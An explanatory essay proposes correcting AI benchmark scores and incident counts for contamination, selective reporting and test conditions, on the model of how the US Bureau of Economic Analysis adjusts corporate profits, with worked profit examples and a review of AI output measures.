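# Adjusted statistics of AI capability and AI incidents, modelled on the official adjustment of company profits

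## AI capability scores and incident counts, and what distorts them

An adjusted statistic is a figure that its publisher has corrected for known faults in the underlying reports. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, has long adjusted company profits in this way. It removes gains that firms made only because prices changed while goods were in stock, puts depreciation on a uniform basis and adds an estimate of income left off tax returns. These adjustments are meant to make profits comparable across firms and years.

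Most figures about artificial intelligence are published without this kind of adjustment. Capability scores measure how well AI models do on tests, and people cite them to argue about which model leads and how fast the field is moving. Incident counts record how often AI systems have caused harm or come close to it. Both depend on what somebody chose to report. Scores often come from the company selling the model, and incident reports usually come from journalists.

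### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 489 real problems from 12 public software projects. The model has to change the code, and the tester then runs test cases on the result. Both descriptions come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government office that tests AI models.

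*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, in order, the decisions needed to produce a score. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. The tester picks the questions, words the prompt and fixes the model's settings, such as how much reasoning it may do before it answers. For longer tasks the tester also needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A program then grades the answers or, where no program can check them, a second language model grades them against written criteria. Finally, the tester combines the individual marks into one number, which can be done in several ways. For example, a model that solves a certain kind of task on 30% of its attempts scores 30% if the score is the average over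 attempts, but about 83% if at least one success in five independent attempts counts as solving the task.

A model's score depends on the test conditions: the prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. The same model can therefore have several scores on one benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices, collected 4,605 published scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks and found 357 cases where a model had more than one published score on the same benchmark. Scores also vary by chance, because a model's output can differ between runs even when the tester turns random sampling off. A short benchmark gives a less precise score, so careful testers publish a margin of error. On PortBench, CAISI's own software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, plus or minus 4.5.

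### From many scores to one index

A benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all score close to 100%. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in spring 2026, all four models in its table scored between 93% and 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but between 41% and 78% on PortBench. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires joining old benchmarks to new ones.

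A plain average will not do it, because models have taken different tests, and 60% on a hard benchmark may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. An index gets round this by estimating two things together: how capable each model is and how difficult each task is. CAISI uses the simplest version, which it borrowed from the statistics of school examinations. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

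p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided other models took both tests.

Capability scores have arbitrary units. On CAISI's scale, a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (1260) has about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro (800). The best-known public index is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI data. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. As of mid-2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks using the method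 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

Who tested a model matters a good deal, because the index is calculated without correcting the scores. If a developer's score is too high, the model's place on the index is too high as well, unless enough independent scores pull it down.

### Who produces the scores

Zhu assembled a table of scores, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection. Third-party leaderboards (public rankings run by outside groups) supplied 33.9% of the scores, the models' developers supplied 26.0%, and Epoch AI's own tests supplied 23.3%. The remaining 16.8% had no attributed source.

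Developers supplied about a quarter of all the scores, and roughly half of those are on the ten benchmarks where an error does most damage to comparisons over time. These ten, out of 64, are the anchor benchmarks, which are used to test both old and new models and so link the different periods of the scale. Developers supplied 40% of the 1,577 scores on the anchor benchmarks, against 19% of the 3,028 scores on all the others.

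The reason seems to be the anchors' age. Six of the ten appeared between 2018 and 2021, and Zhu classes five of those six as developer-reported. To widen the range of difficulty in its index, Epoch AI added older benchmarks and took their scores from the technical reports and model cards that developers publish alongside their models.

### Three distortions

**Contamination** is a rise in a model's score because test questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Yet CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on because CAISI keeps the tasks private. By CAISI's figures, the two models are only about four points apart on the public SWE-Bench Verified (75 against 79) but about 18 points apart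 on PortBench. Contamination would produce this pattern, but GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at the one skill PortBench tests, which is rewriting a program in another programming language. Outsiders can rarely settle the matter from a developer's disclosures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it.

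**Selective reporting** means publishing some test results, model variants or runs and leaving out others because of how they turned out. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance, it was level with one released eight months earlier. Such a gap can arise even when the published scores are accurate. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and got the same score as DeepSeek. V4 Pro's weak results were on tests absent from DeepSeek's report, such as a set of hacking challenges where it scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

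Still, the six-month gap between the two estimates does not reliably measure selection. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, which is private, and nobody outside the company knows which tests it ran but did not report. Some of the gap may also come from contamination of the public benchmarks.

The last distortion comes from **test conditions that the developer chose**. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a few lines of prompt that Z.ai had written for the model. That is a large effect, since the five models in CAISI's table scored within four points of each other on each of the three mathematics benchmarks.

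This need not be improper. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt that suits a model badly gives a poor idea of what the model can do, and its guidance allows testers to adapt prompts when the aim is to find a model's best performance. But comparing one model's tuned score with another model's untuned score can mislead readers. Independent testers' own conditions also affect scores. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those others report, probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and computing budget. A correction for test conditions would therefore sometimes have to raise a score.

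### What an incident count measures

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly caused it. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, settled in 2024 on a definition that requires direct or indirect harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors build largely from news coverage, also includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists practical uses for such records: preventing repeats, noticing new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance.

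According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically and in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. This gap reflects the different ways the two sources collect incidents rather than a sudden rise in danger.

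An increase within a single database can also have several causes. One is greater exposure, meaning more AI use during which incidents could happen. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025, incidents per unit of use fell that year, even though the count reached a record. Another is greater attention, because more reporters covering the subject will find more cases even if incidents are no more frequent. A count also gives every incident the same weight. The notes to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) mention deepfake impersonation, accidents, and wrongful arrests after biased facial recognition, and each such incident adds one to the total.

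None of this shows that harm is flat. The same notes warn of undercounting, especially in regions with little media coverage, and unreported harm could be growing faster than the count. Booth (2026), reporting for TIME, quotes an editor of the AI Incident Database who takes the entries as evidence that AI is already causing real harm. The entries are good evidence for that claim, but they cannot be used to measure the rate of harm.

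### The missing synthesis, and a proposal

Bengio and colleagues found that no single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities exists. They describe existing reviews, including their own, as static snapshots of a fast-moving field. They add that there is no widely accepted way of classifying capabilities, so policymakers have to assemble an overall picture themselves from a patchwork of benchmarks.

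Epoch AI's index comes closest to filling the gap because the group keeps adding new results, but it does not remove the distortions. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, so it combines those scores with results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overestimates their models. Adding better data reduces an error, but adjusting the index in the way company profits are adjusted would mean estimating the error, subtracting it and publishing the amount.

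The proposal is to adjust AI statistics in the way that official statisticians adjust company profits. An institution would define exactly what it wants to measure and collect the scores as reported. It would then convert them to common test conditions, subtract an estimate for contamination and add estimates for results that developers left out. It would publish the adjusted figure beside the reported one, in a table showing each correction and its margin of error, and revise it as better evidence arrived. It would treat incident counts similarly, adding an estimate for unreported incidents and dividing by exposure.

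No official body appears to have adopted this, as of December 2026. Official work so far is mostly guidance on running tests, or individual components of such a system. In January 2026 CAISI released a voluntary guide for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which notes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, has started a voluntary testing programme that, according to Defense One (2026), gives models blind data under common scoring rules, beginning with image analysis. The OECD has trial indicators that compare AI with human abilities. Zhu reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no statistical quality adjustment to the software prices in its consumer price index, and that using benchmark scores for this purpose is so far only a suggestion from two economists.

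CAISI's capability estimates were the nearest official counterpart. They placed many models on one scale, using benchmarks fixed in advance, some of them private, and comparable computing budgets and scaffolds. They did not correct developers' scores line by line, and they have stopped appearing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the office, since renamed, had no permanent leader, was allocated $10 million a year and no longer published its research.

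## How the US profit figure is adjusted, line by line

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) aims to measure the income corporations earn from current production, meaning the goods and services they produce during the period. It does this because the national accounts rest on the identity "income equals production", whose history BEA traces in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021). Suppose a bakery earns 50 from selling bread and gains another 200 by selling its old shop for more than it paid. Only the 50 came from production, so counting the full 250 would add 200 of income to the accounts with no production to match it.

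BEA calculates its featured measure, profits from current production, in two stages. It first converts the income reported on tax returns into book profits, a step that includes the misreporting adjustment. It then adds the inventory valuation adjustment and the capital consumption adjustment, either of which can be negative.

### Why BEA starts from tax returns

Most US businesses calculate their profits twice, using accounting standards for their reports to shareholders and lenders, and tax law for the return they file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The two results can differ widely. A corporation may show its shareholders a profit in a year when its tax return shows little or none, as York explains in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank.

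*Corporate Profits* (2019), a chapter of BEA's methods handbook, explains why BEA prefers the tax figures where it has them. Tax law defines receipts and expenses precisely, and its definitions are mostly closer to what BEA wants to measure. Accounting standards leave companies more freedom, for instance in deciding how long their equipment will last. Companies also sometimes record an extraordinary loss in their shareholder reports before they have incurred the expense. Finally, tax data cover all incorporated businesses, including those whose shares are not publicly traded.

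The drawback is that IRS tabulations arrive two to three years after the year they describe. For the 2026 annual update, BEA expected to have returns only up to 2023, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). For more recent periods, BEA therefore starts from the last estimate based on tax returns and updates it separately for about 75 industries. It estimates the change in profits mainly from a quarterly Census Bureau survey and samples of shareholder reports, from which it first removes one-off items such as write-downs.

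### The inventory valuation adjustment

A shop buys a unit of some product for 80. By the time it sells the unit for 110, a replacement costs 100.

- Book profit is 110 − 80 = 30.
- Profit at current cost is 110 − 100 = 10.
- The inventory valuation adjustment is 10 − 30 = −20.

The shop made 10 by trading and the other 20 by owning the unit while its price rose. BEA does not count the 20 as income from production.

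When prices fall, the adjustment is positive. If the shop had paid 120 for the unit, with the other two prices unchanged, it would have booked a loss of 10. The adjustment would be +20, and profit at current cost would again be 10. Some firms already record the goods they sell at current cost, so BEA converts only the part of business accounts that uses older prices.

The adjustment for all corporations was +$52.8 billion in 2015 and about −$256 billion in 2021, when prices were rising fast. The 2021 adjustment was almost 8% of that year's book profits. It is calculated here as the difference between two published BEA series, the *National income* series for book profits and *Corporate profits with inventory valuation adjustment*.

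### The capital consumption adjustment

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a firm charges against its income each year. Tax law sets the schedule, which Congress changes to encourage investment. Since 2002, Congress has repeatedly allowed "bonus" depreciation, which lets firms deduct a large part of an asset's cost in the first year. The 2025 tax law restored a 100% bonus for equipment and other shorter-lived assets, up from the 40% that would otherwise have applied that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

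The capital consumption adjustment has two parts. The first replaces the tax schedule with uniform asset lives and depreciation patterns based on evidence of how assets lose value. The second revalues that depreciation at current prices, for the same reason that BEA revalues inventories.

For example, a firm earns 50 a year before depreciation and buys a machine for 100. The machine lasts five years and is assumed, for simplicity, to lose 20 in value each year. In the second year the price of a new machine rises to 110, so a year's wear then costs 22. Under the 40% rule the firm deducts 40 at once and spreads the remaining 60 over five years, at 12 a year. Under the 100% rule it deducts the full 100 at once.

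| | 40% bonus, year 1 | 40% bonus, year 2 | 100% bonus, year 1 | 100% bonus, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before depreciation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tax depreciation | 52 | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| Book profit | −2 | 38 | −50 | 50 |
| Adjustment to uniform depreciation | +32 | −8 | +80 | −20 |
| Adjustment to current prices | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Adjusted profit | 30 | 28 | 30 | 28 |

The choice of rule greatly changes book profit but has no direct effect on adjusted profit. BEA says its pre-tax measure did not respond to the earlier bonus laws because it uses an estimate of the capital actually used up in production. The 2025 law works the same way, so the same should be true of it. The law can still affect adjusted profits indirectly if it leads firms to invest more. It also raises profits after tax, since firms pay less tax at first.

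The first bonus covered tax years 2002 to 2004. For domestic corporations, the part of the adjustment that imposes uniform depreciation fell from +$152 billion in 2004 to −$25 billion in 2005, according to DBnomics' copy of BEA's table *Capital Consumption Adjustment by Legal Form of Organization and Type of Adjustment*. Firms that had taken their deductions early had less left to deduct, so book profits went from too low to too high within a year.

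Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. Book profits rose by less than 1%, from $4,179 billion to $4,214 billion. Profits from current production rose by about 7%, from $3,802 billion to $4,078 billion, according to BEA's *Corporate Profits* (2026) page before the September revision. By subtraction, the capital consumption adjustment was about −$368 billion in 2024 and −$80 billion in 2025. A law that enlarges tax deductions would shift the adjustment in this direction, but the totals do not separate its effect from other causes.

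### The misreporting adjustment

Some corporations leave income off their tax returns or deduct more than the law allows. BEA estimates the missing profit from IRS audits:

1. The IRS audits a small sample of corporations and recommends how much additional tax they should pay.
2. The corporations can appeal. Each case ends with a settlement and a payment, and BEA counts only the tax that the IRS actually collects.
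3. The IRS publishes the recommended amounts by size of company, but the collected amount only as a single total. BEA divides total tax collected by total tax recommended and applies this ratio to each size class.
4. BEA scales the result up from the audited firms to all firms.
5. It divides the additional tax by the statutory tax rate, which turns an amount of tax into an amount of profit.

This works only for firms with taxable profits. For firms that report losses, BEA adds a percentage of those losses, based on historical research.

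Suppose the IRS audits 2% of small firms and recommends $2 million in additional tax, and audits half of large firms and recommends $20 million. It collects $11 million of the $22 million, so the ratio of collected to recommended tax is 0.5. Applying that ratio to each class gives $1 million for the audited small firms and $10 million for the audited large ones. Dividing each amount by the share of firms audited gives $50 million and $20 million, or $70 million in total. At the 35% tax rate in force in 2015, this corresponds to $200 million of unreported profit.

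Using a single ratio can distort the estimate. Suppose the small firms paid everything the auditors asked for, while the large firms, with better lawyers, paid only $9 million of their $20 million. The IRS would publish the same totals, but the true figure would be about $337 million. The method also assumes that audited firms resemble the others of their size. If the IRS picks returns that look suspicious, scaling up will overstate the missing income. The estimate omits income hidden too well for auditors to find.

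Audit data also arrive late, so BEA uses judgement to extend the adjustment to more recent years. The adjustment is large and can change abruptly. It rose from $426 billion in 2020 to $606 billion in 2021, according to BEA's *Adjustment for misreporting on income tax returns*, a series that goes back to 1929.

### From $1,927.5 billion to $2,057.3 billion

BEA publishes a table every year that reconciles the IRS total with book profits. The version below groups the smaller lines and adds the two later adjustments.

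| 2015 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Receipts less deductions on tax returns | 1,927.5 |
| Misreporting adjustment | +367.3 |
| Gains from selling property, including securities | −297.7 |
| Dividends from other US corporations | −294.1 |
| Foreign income, moved to BEA's definition | +141.5 |
| Other differences in definition and coverage | +289.6 |
| **Book profits** | **2,134.2** |
| Inventory valuation adjustment | +52.8 |
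| Capital consumption adjustment: uniform depreciation | +54.7 |
| Capital consumption adjustment: current prices | −184.5 |
| **Profits from current production** | **2,057.3** |

The lines do not add up exactly because of rounding. The misreporting adjustment equals 19% of the income on the tax returns. It is almost five times the $77.0 billion that the inventory and depreciation adjustments together take off.

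Most of the remaining lines adjust for differences in definition. BEA removes dividends that one US corporation receives from another because they are not income from the recipient's own production. It adds the income of the Federal Reserve banks ($101.2 billion), which file no tax returns. It also treats research and software as investments that wear out over several years, even where tax law lets firms deduct the spending at once. This treatment added $93.8 billion.

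The name "book profits" is slightly misleading, because no company reported the $2,134.2 billion. BEA had already made more than a dozen corrections to reach that number.

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 25 November, uses the same framework. It reports that profits from current production rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $384.0 billion in the second. BEA's *Corporate Profits* page gave the second-quarter level as $4,709.5 billion, so the new level is about $4,916 billion at an annual rate. BEA will revise these estimates once it has the tax returns.

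### The boom that the adjusted series left out

In the late 1990s several popular measures of corporate profits rose steeply, but BEA's did not. BEA attributes the rise mainly to capital gains, which are profits from selling assets that have gone up in price. It removes these gains before arriving at book profits, in the line that subtracted $297.7 billion in 2015. The later adjustments for inventory and depreciation do not explain why BEA's measure differed.

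The popular measures would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether companies were earning more from what they produced. BEA's series, which missed the boom, was a better guide to that, but it was too narrow to show how much richer companies had become.

The choice of measure has also affected longer trends. The Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in Corporate Economic Profits and Tax Payments, 1998 to 2017* (2023) found that profits from current production had grown relative to the economy while federal corporate tax payments had not. Changes in tax rates could not explain this, and the office attributed it to a growing gap between those profits and the income subject to corporate tax.

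This matters for AI because people use capability scores mostly to judge trends. An error that inflates every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the estimated rate of progress. But if contamination or selective reporting has become more common, part of the measured progress is an error, much as part of the profit boom was a rise in asset prices.

### Changing a definition and correcting a report

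The inventory valuation adjustment and the capital consumption adjustment convert profit from one definition to another. The shop that booked a profit of 30 followed the rules and reported truthfully, and BEA adjusts its figure only because BEA defines profit differently. The misreporting adjustment, by contrast, corrects reports that were wrong under the rules the filers were supposed to follow.

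The misreporting adjustment raises profits because firms pay tax on the profits they report and so have a reason to underreport them. AI developers usually have a reason to overstate their scores, since high scores attract customers and investors, so a correction would normally lower the scores. Companies have little to gain from publicising harm that their products caused, so a correction to incident counts would raise the total, as it does with profits.

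Without the developers' cooperation, a statistical body could announce standard test conditions and convert scores to them, and it could do this without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But to correct for results that developers left out, it would need evidence about tests that only the developers have seen.

### The nearest counterparts in AI

What follows is an analogy, and it fits some of the corrections better than others.

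**Inventory gains and contamination.** The shop did receive the extra 20, and a model that has seen the test questions does answer them correctly. Both reported figures are accurate, but they include something besides what the reader wants to know. Neither inventory gains nor contamination requires bad intent, since test questions can get into training data by accident.

BEA's correction for price changes is easier to calculate than a correction for contamination, because BEA can look up what goods cost now and what they cost before. A tester has to estimate what a model would have scored if it had never seen the questions. A developer can also contaminate a benchmark on purpose, in which case the correction is closer to the misreporting adjustment.

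**Uniform depreciation and common test conditions.** Two firms with identical machines can report different profits because they use different depreciation schedules. Likewise, one model can get different scores under different test conditions. In both cases, applying one set of conventions to everyone makes the results comparable, even though some of the conventions will be arbitrary.

Depreciation is easier to adjust than an AI test score, partly because the errors in it eventually cancel out. A firm cannot deduct more than it paid for a machine, so larger deductions now mean smaller ones later. In the example above, the adjustments to uniform depreciation sum to zero over the machine's five years under either tax rule. When a developer gets a higher score by giving its model a larger computing budget, no later score is lower as a result. BEA can also calculate uniform depreciation from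 data on past investment, whereas a tester generally has to run the model again to adjust a score.

**Audits and selective reporting.** An auditor compares a tax return with the firm's records and finds what is missing. The AI equivalent would be to compare a developer's published scores with a complete log of the tests it ran. Repeating a published test, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, does not reveal results the developer left out.

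The word "misreporting" would also be unfair to many developers. A firm that omits taxable income breaks the law, but a developer that publishes only its five best benchmark results out of twenty has usually broken no rule, because none specifies which results it must publish. Someone would have to define a complete report before anyone could measure how far developers fall short of it.

### What profits have and AI scores lack

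Profits share a unit of account, the dollar, so BEA can add and subtract its corrections and readers can check the sum. Benchmark percentages are harder to correct this way, because a change of five percentage points can be small or very large. With the logistic formula that CAISI uses, and for tasks of equal difficulty, an improvement from 50% to 55% adds about 35 points on CAISI's scale, while an improvement from 94% to 99% adds about 320. Every firm already uses dollars, but their value changes, so BEA needs the inventory adjustment and half of the depreciation adjustment to correct for that.

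The law requires corporations to file tax returns whether or not they had a good year, and the IRS tabulations include nearly all active corporations with more than $50 million in assets, plus a sample of smaller ones. AI developers, by contrast, choose which scores to publish. Their technical reports resemble shareholder reports, which come out quickly, are written for outsiders the company wants to impress, and leave room for choice in the definitions. BEA uses shareholder reports mainly to extend its estimates until it has better data. AI has no equivalent of the tax return that could replace developers' reports.

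**Audits.** The IRS can demand records, and its audits end in payments that give BEA a definite figure to scale up. Nobody appears to draw a sample of AI developers and check their published scores against everything they ran. Without such a sample, an estimate of what developers leave out has to rely on indirect evidence.

Even if AI had all of these, another difficulty would remain, because BEA adjusts totals, while readers of AI scores mostly want to compare particular models, often from only a handful of developers. BEA's misreporting adjustment estimates how much income all corporations together left out, but it cannot identify how much any one of them hid. BEA does not even publish the capital consumption adjustment by industry, because it has no estimates at that level. An average correction to AI scores of, say, three points might give a better picture of progress in the whole field,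 but it would penalise a developer that published everything and be too lenient on one that published only its best results.

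## Choosing what the indicator should measure

BEA took 20 off the shop's profit in the inventory example because it wanted to measure income from current production. Someone who wanted to know how much richer the shop's owner had become would have left the 20 in. The right adjustment to an AI score also depends on what the score is used for.

Suppose a developer accurately reports that its model solves 70% of a set of software tasks with the developer's own scaffold. The same model solves 60% with a plain scaffold that testers use for every model, and 75% with the best scaffold anyone has built. A statistician comparing models under identical conditions would subtract 10 points from the reported figure. One estimating what the model can do when experts use it would add 5, and one describing the product that customers buy would make no adjustment.

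### Which model, and under what conditions

No test measures a model alone, since every test needs at least a prompt and a scoring rule. In practice, "the model alone" means the model with a minimal scaffold that is the same for every model tested. Using the same scaffold is a good basis for comparing models, but a minimal one understates what people get from a coding product whose maker has spent months on the scaffold.

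An agency also has to choose between measuring typical performance and best achievable performance, which can differ widely. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a mock mathematics contest without extended reasoning and 78% when it could reason for up to 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). The agency could publish both. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the work of improving scaffolds, tools and prompts to get better results.

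Typical performance and best achievable performance are both hard to define. Typical performance depends on how people use a model, and the developer can see that far better than anyone else. Best achievable performance has no natural limit, because someone may later find a better scaffold. An agency would have to define it as the best result that testers reach within a stated budget by a stated date.

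Some models are available only to their developer. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An indicator limited to released models would have left out this higher score.

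To include internal models, an agency needs access to them, which comes with conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An agency working under such terms could publish a figure but not show how it was calculated.

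### Whose models count, and how much

An average also needs a population and weights. In the example below, three models have fixed scores on a capability scale. Model C goes on sale in the second year, when total use doubles.

| Model | Score | Price per unit of use | Use in year 1 | Use in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | $1 | 50 | 120 |
| B | 140 | $5 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 160 | $20 | – | 20 |

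The same facts produce very different rates of progress:

| Target | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Year 2 if C's score should be 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | 140 | 160 | +20 | 150 |
| Average model on sale | 130 | 140 | +10 | 137 |
| Average weighted by spending | 137 | 147 | +10 | 142 |
| Average weighted by use | 130 | 130 | 0 | 129 |

The frontier rises by 20 points while the average weighted by use stays flat, because most of the new use goes to the cheap model. This can happen without anyone switching to a weaker model. Average wages can stall in the same way when many unemployed people find low-paid work.

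The last column shows what happens if testers find that contamination inflated C's score by 10 points. The correction takes 10 points off the frontier but only 1 off the average weighted by use. An agency can therefore accept a poor contamination estimate for a rarely used model if it tracks the weighted average, but not if it tracks the frontier.

Each set of weights has its own bias. Weighting by spending ignores free use. Weighting by tokens favours models that write long answers, and weighting by users counts a person who asks one question a month the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

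"Economy-wide" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the AI that a country's residents use or to the AI that its data centres produce. The two could differ greatly in a country that relies mostly on foreign models.

### Three candidates and their units

**A capability scale** has abstract units, so a score means little until someone translates it into results on a familiar test. GPT-4o scored about 129 on Epoch AI's scale and 6% on the mock mathematics contest, while GPT-5 scored about 150 on the scale and around 90% on the contest. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, the same 21-point difference corresponded to a rise from zero to about 26%.

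**Task length** is measured in human working time, a more intuitive unit. METR's version estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A reader can picture a two-hour task without knowing about benchmarks. But the figure depends on the chosen success rate and the kind of task, and a long task is not always a hard one.

These two indicators can agree on the direction of a change but differ on its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's measure showed an acceleration of 40% in October of that year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as degrees Celsius do. If so, "progress has nearly doubled" describes the index, and another reasonable index could give a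 different number, so claims about the order of the models are safer than claims about the size of an acceleration.

**Quality-adjusted AI output** measures how much AI an economy produces, in constant-price dollars, the unit national accountants already use. It can therefore grow quickly even if the best model does not improve.

### The Bank of Canada working paper

The most complete attempt at an output measure is by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper on the United States. It is independent research and not an official statistic, and Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute. The estimate has five steps:

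1. Start from the electricity that AI data centres use and convert it into hours of work for each type of chip.
2. Value each hour at the lowest contract rate for renting that chip. This gives total spending on computing, including computing that companies do for themselves.
3. Assume that half the computing serves users and half goes into training and research, because hardly any data on the split exist.
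4. Divide the spending on serving users by a price index for AI of constant quality. The index follows the cheapest model in each band of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The price per token fell by about 97% a year. Answers also grew about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price fell by about 94%, or sixteenfold.
5. For training, combine the growth in physical computing with an earlier estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year.

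Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Because prices fell sixteenfold a year, output for users grew about 39-fold a year. Training output grew about ninefold a year, and total output about 24-fold.

Most of that growth comes from the price index. If quality-adjusted prices had fallen eightfold a year instead of sixteenfold, output for users would have grown about 20-fold. The assumed equal split also matters, because the total is the average of the two growth rates. If 70% of the computing had served users, the calculated growth for 2024 would be about 30-fold.

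Contamination can also distort the price index. Suppose the cheapest model in a performance band costs $10, and a $2 model enters the band only because contamination raised its score. The index then records a false 80% price cut for that band, which inflates the output estimate. Adjusted capability scores would therefore improve the economic statistics built on them.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and they assume stable profit margins for AI companies. They rightly argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if their quality adjustment were somewhat too generous, but the precise growth rates deserve little weight.

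### AI in the national accounts

The working paper's most modest proposal is a satellite account, a set of tables separate from the main accounts that leaves GDP unchanged. It would bring together AI activity now spread across cloud computing, software and professional services. BEA has already built such an account for the digital economy. The paper also suggests treating trained models as a separate type of investment, alongside research and software.

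"AI GDP" is a bigger departure because it treats all data centres and AI laboratories as an island economy that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces, including new models, minus what it imports. Korinek and McKelvey estimate this at about $251 billion for 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

At 2023 prices, however, the 2025 figure becomes $31.2 trillion, more than the US GDP of 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The number is a useful index of productive capacity, but reading it as a share of the economy would be badly misleading.

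Most AI output is an input to other products, so it does not add directly to ordinary GDP. If AI's quality gains had passed fully into final products, real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The paper presents these figures as an upper bound.

### Matching the target to the use

Price and output statistics should use the typical performance of released products, including their scaffolds, weighted by spending. Zhu's AI price index is another attempt at such a statistic. These statistics should exclude an internal model until its developer sells it or, under the working paper's broader definition, uses it to produce something.

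A government department or company choosing a model needs to know how particular products perform on tasks like its own, with the scaffold and computing budget it will pay for. Averages are of little use for this. The most helpful adjustment is converting results to common test conditions, which should match the buyer's own.

An indicator for safety thresholds needs to measure the best performance achievable with the strongest model, including internal models. These thresholds usually concern specific dangers. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. The tests measure how much the model's help raises the novices' success rate, which cannot be determined from a general capability score.

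Two chief scientists recently debated whether a general measure could also serve safety. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written for OpenAI, argued for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss appears to reflect changes in pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

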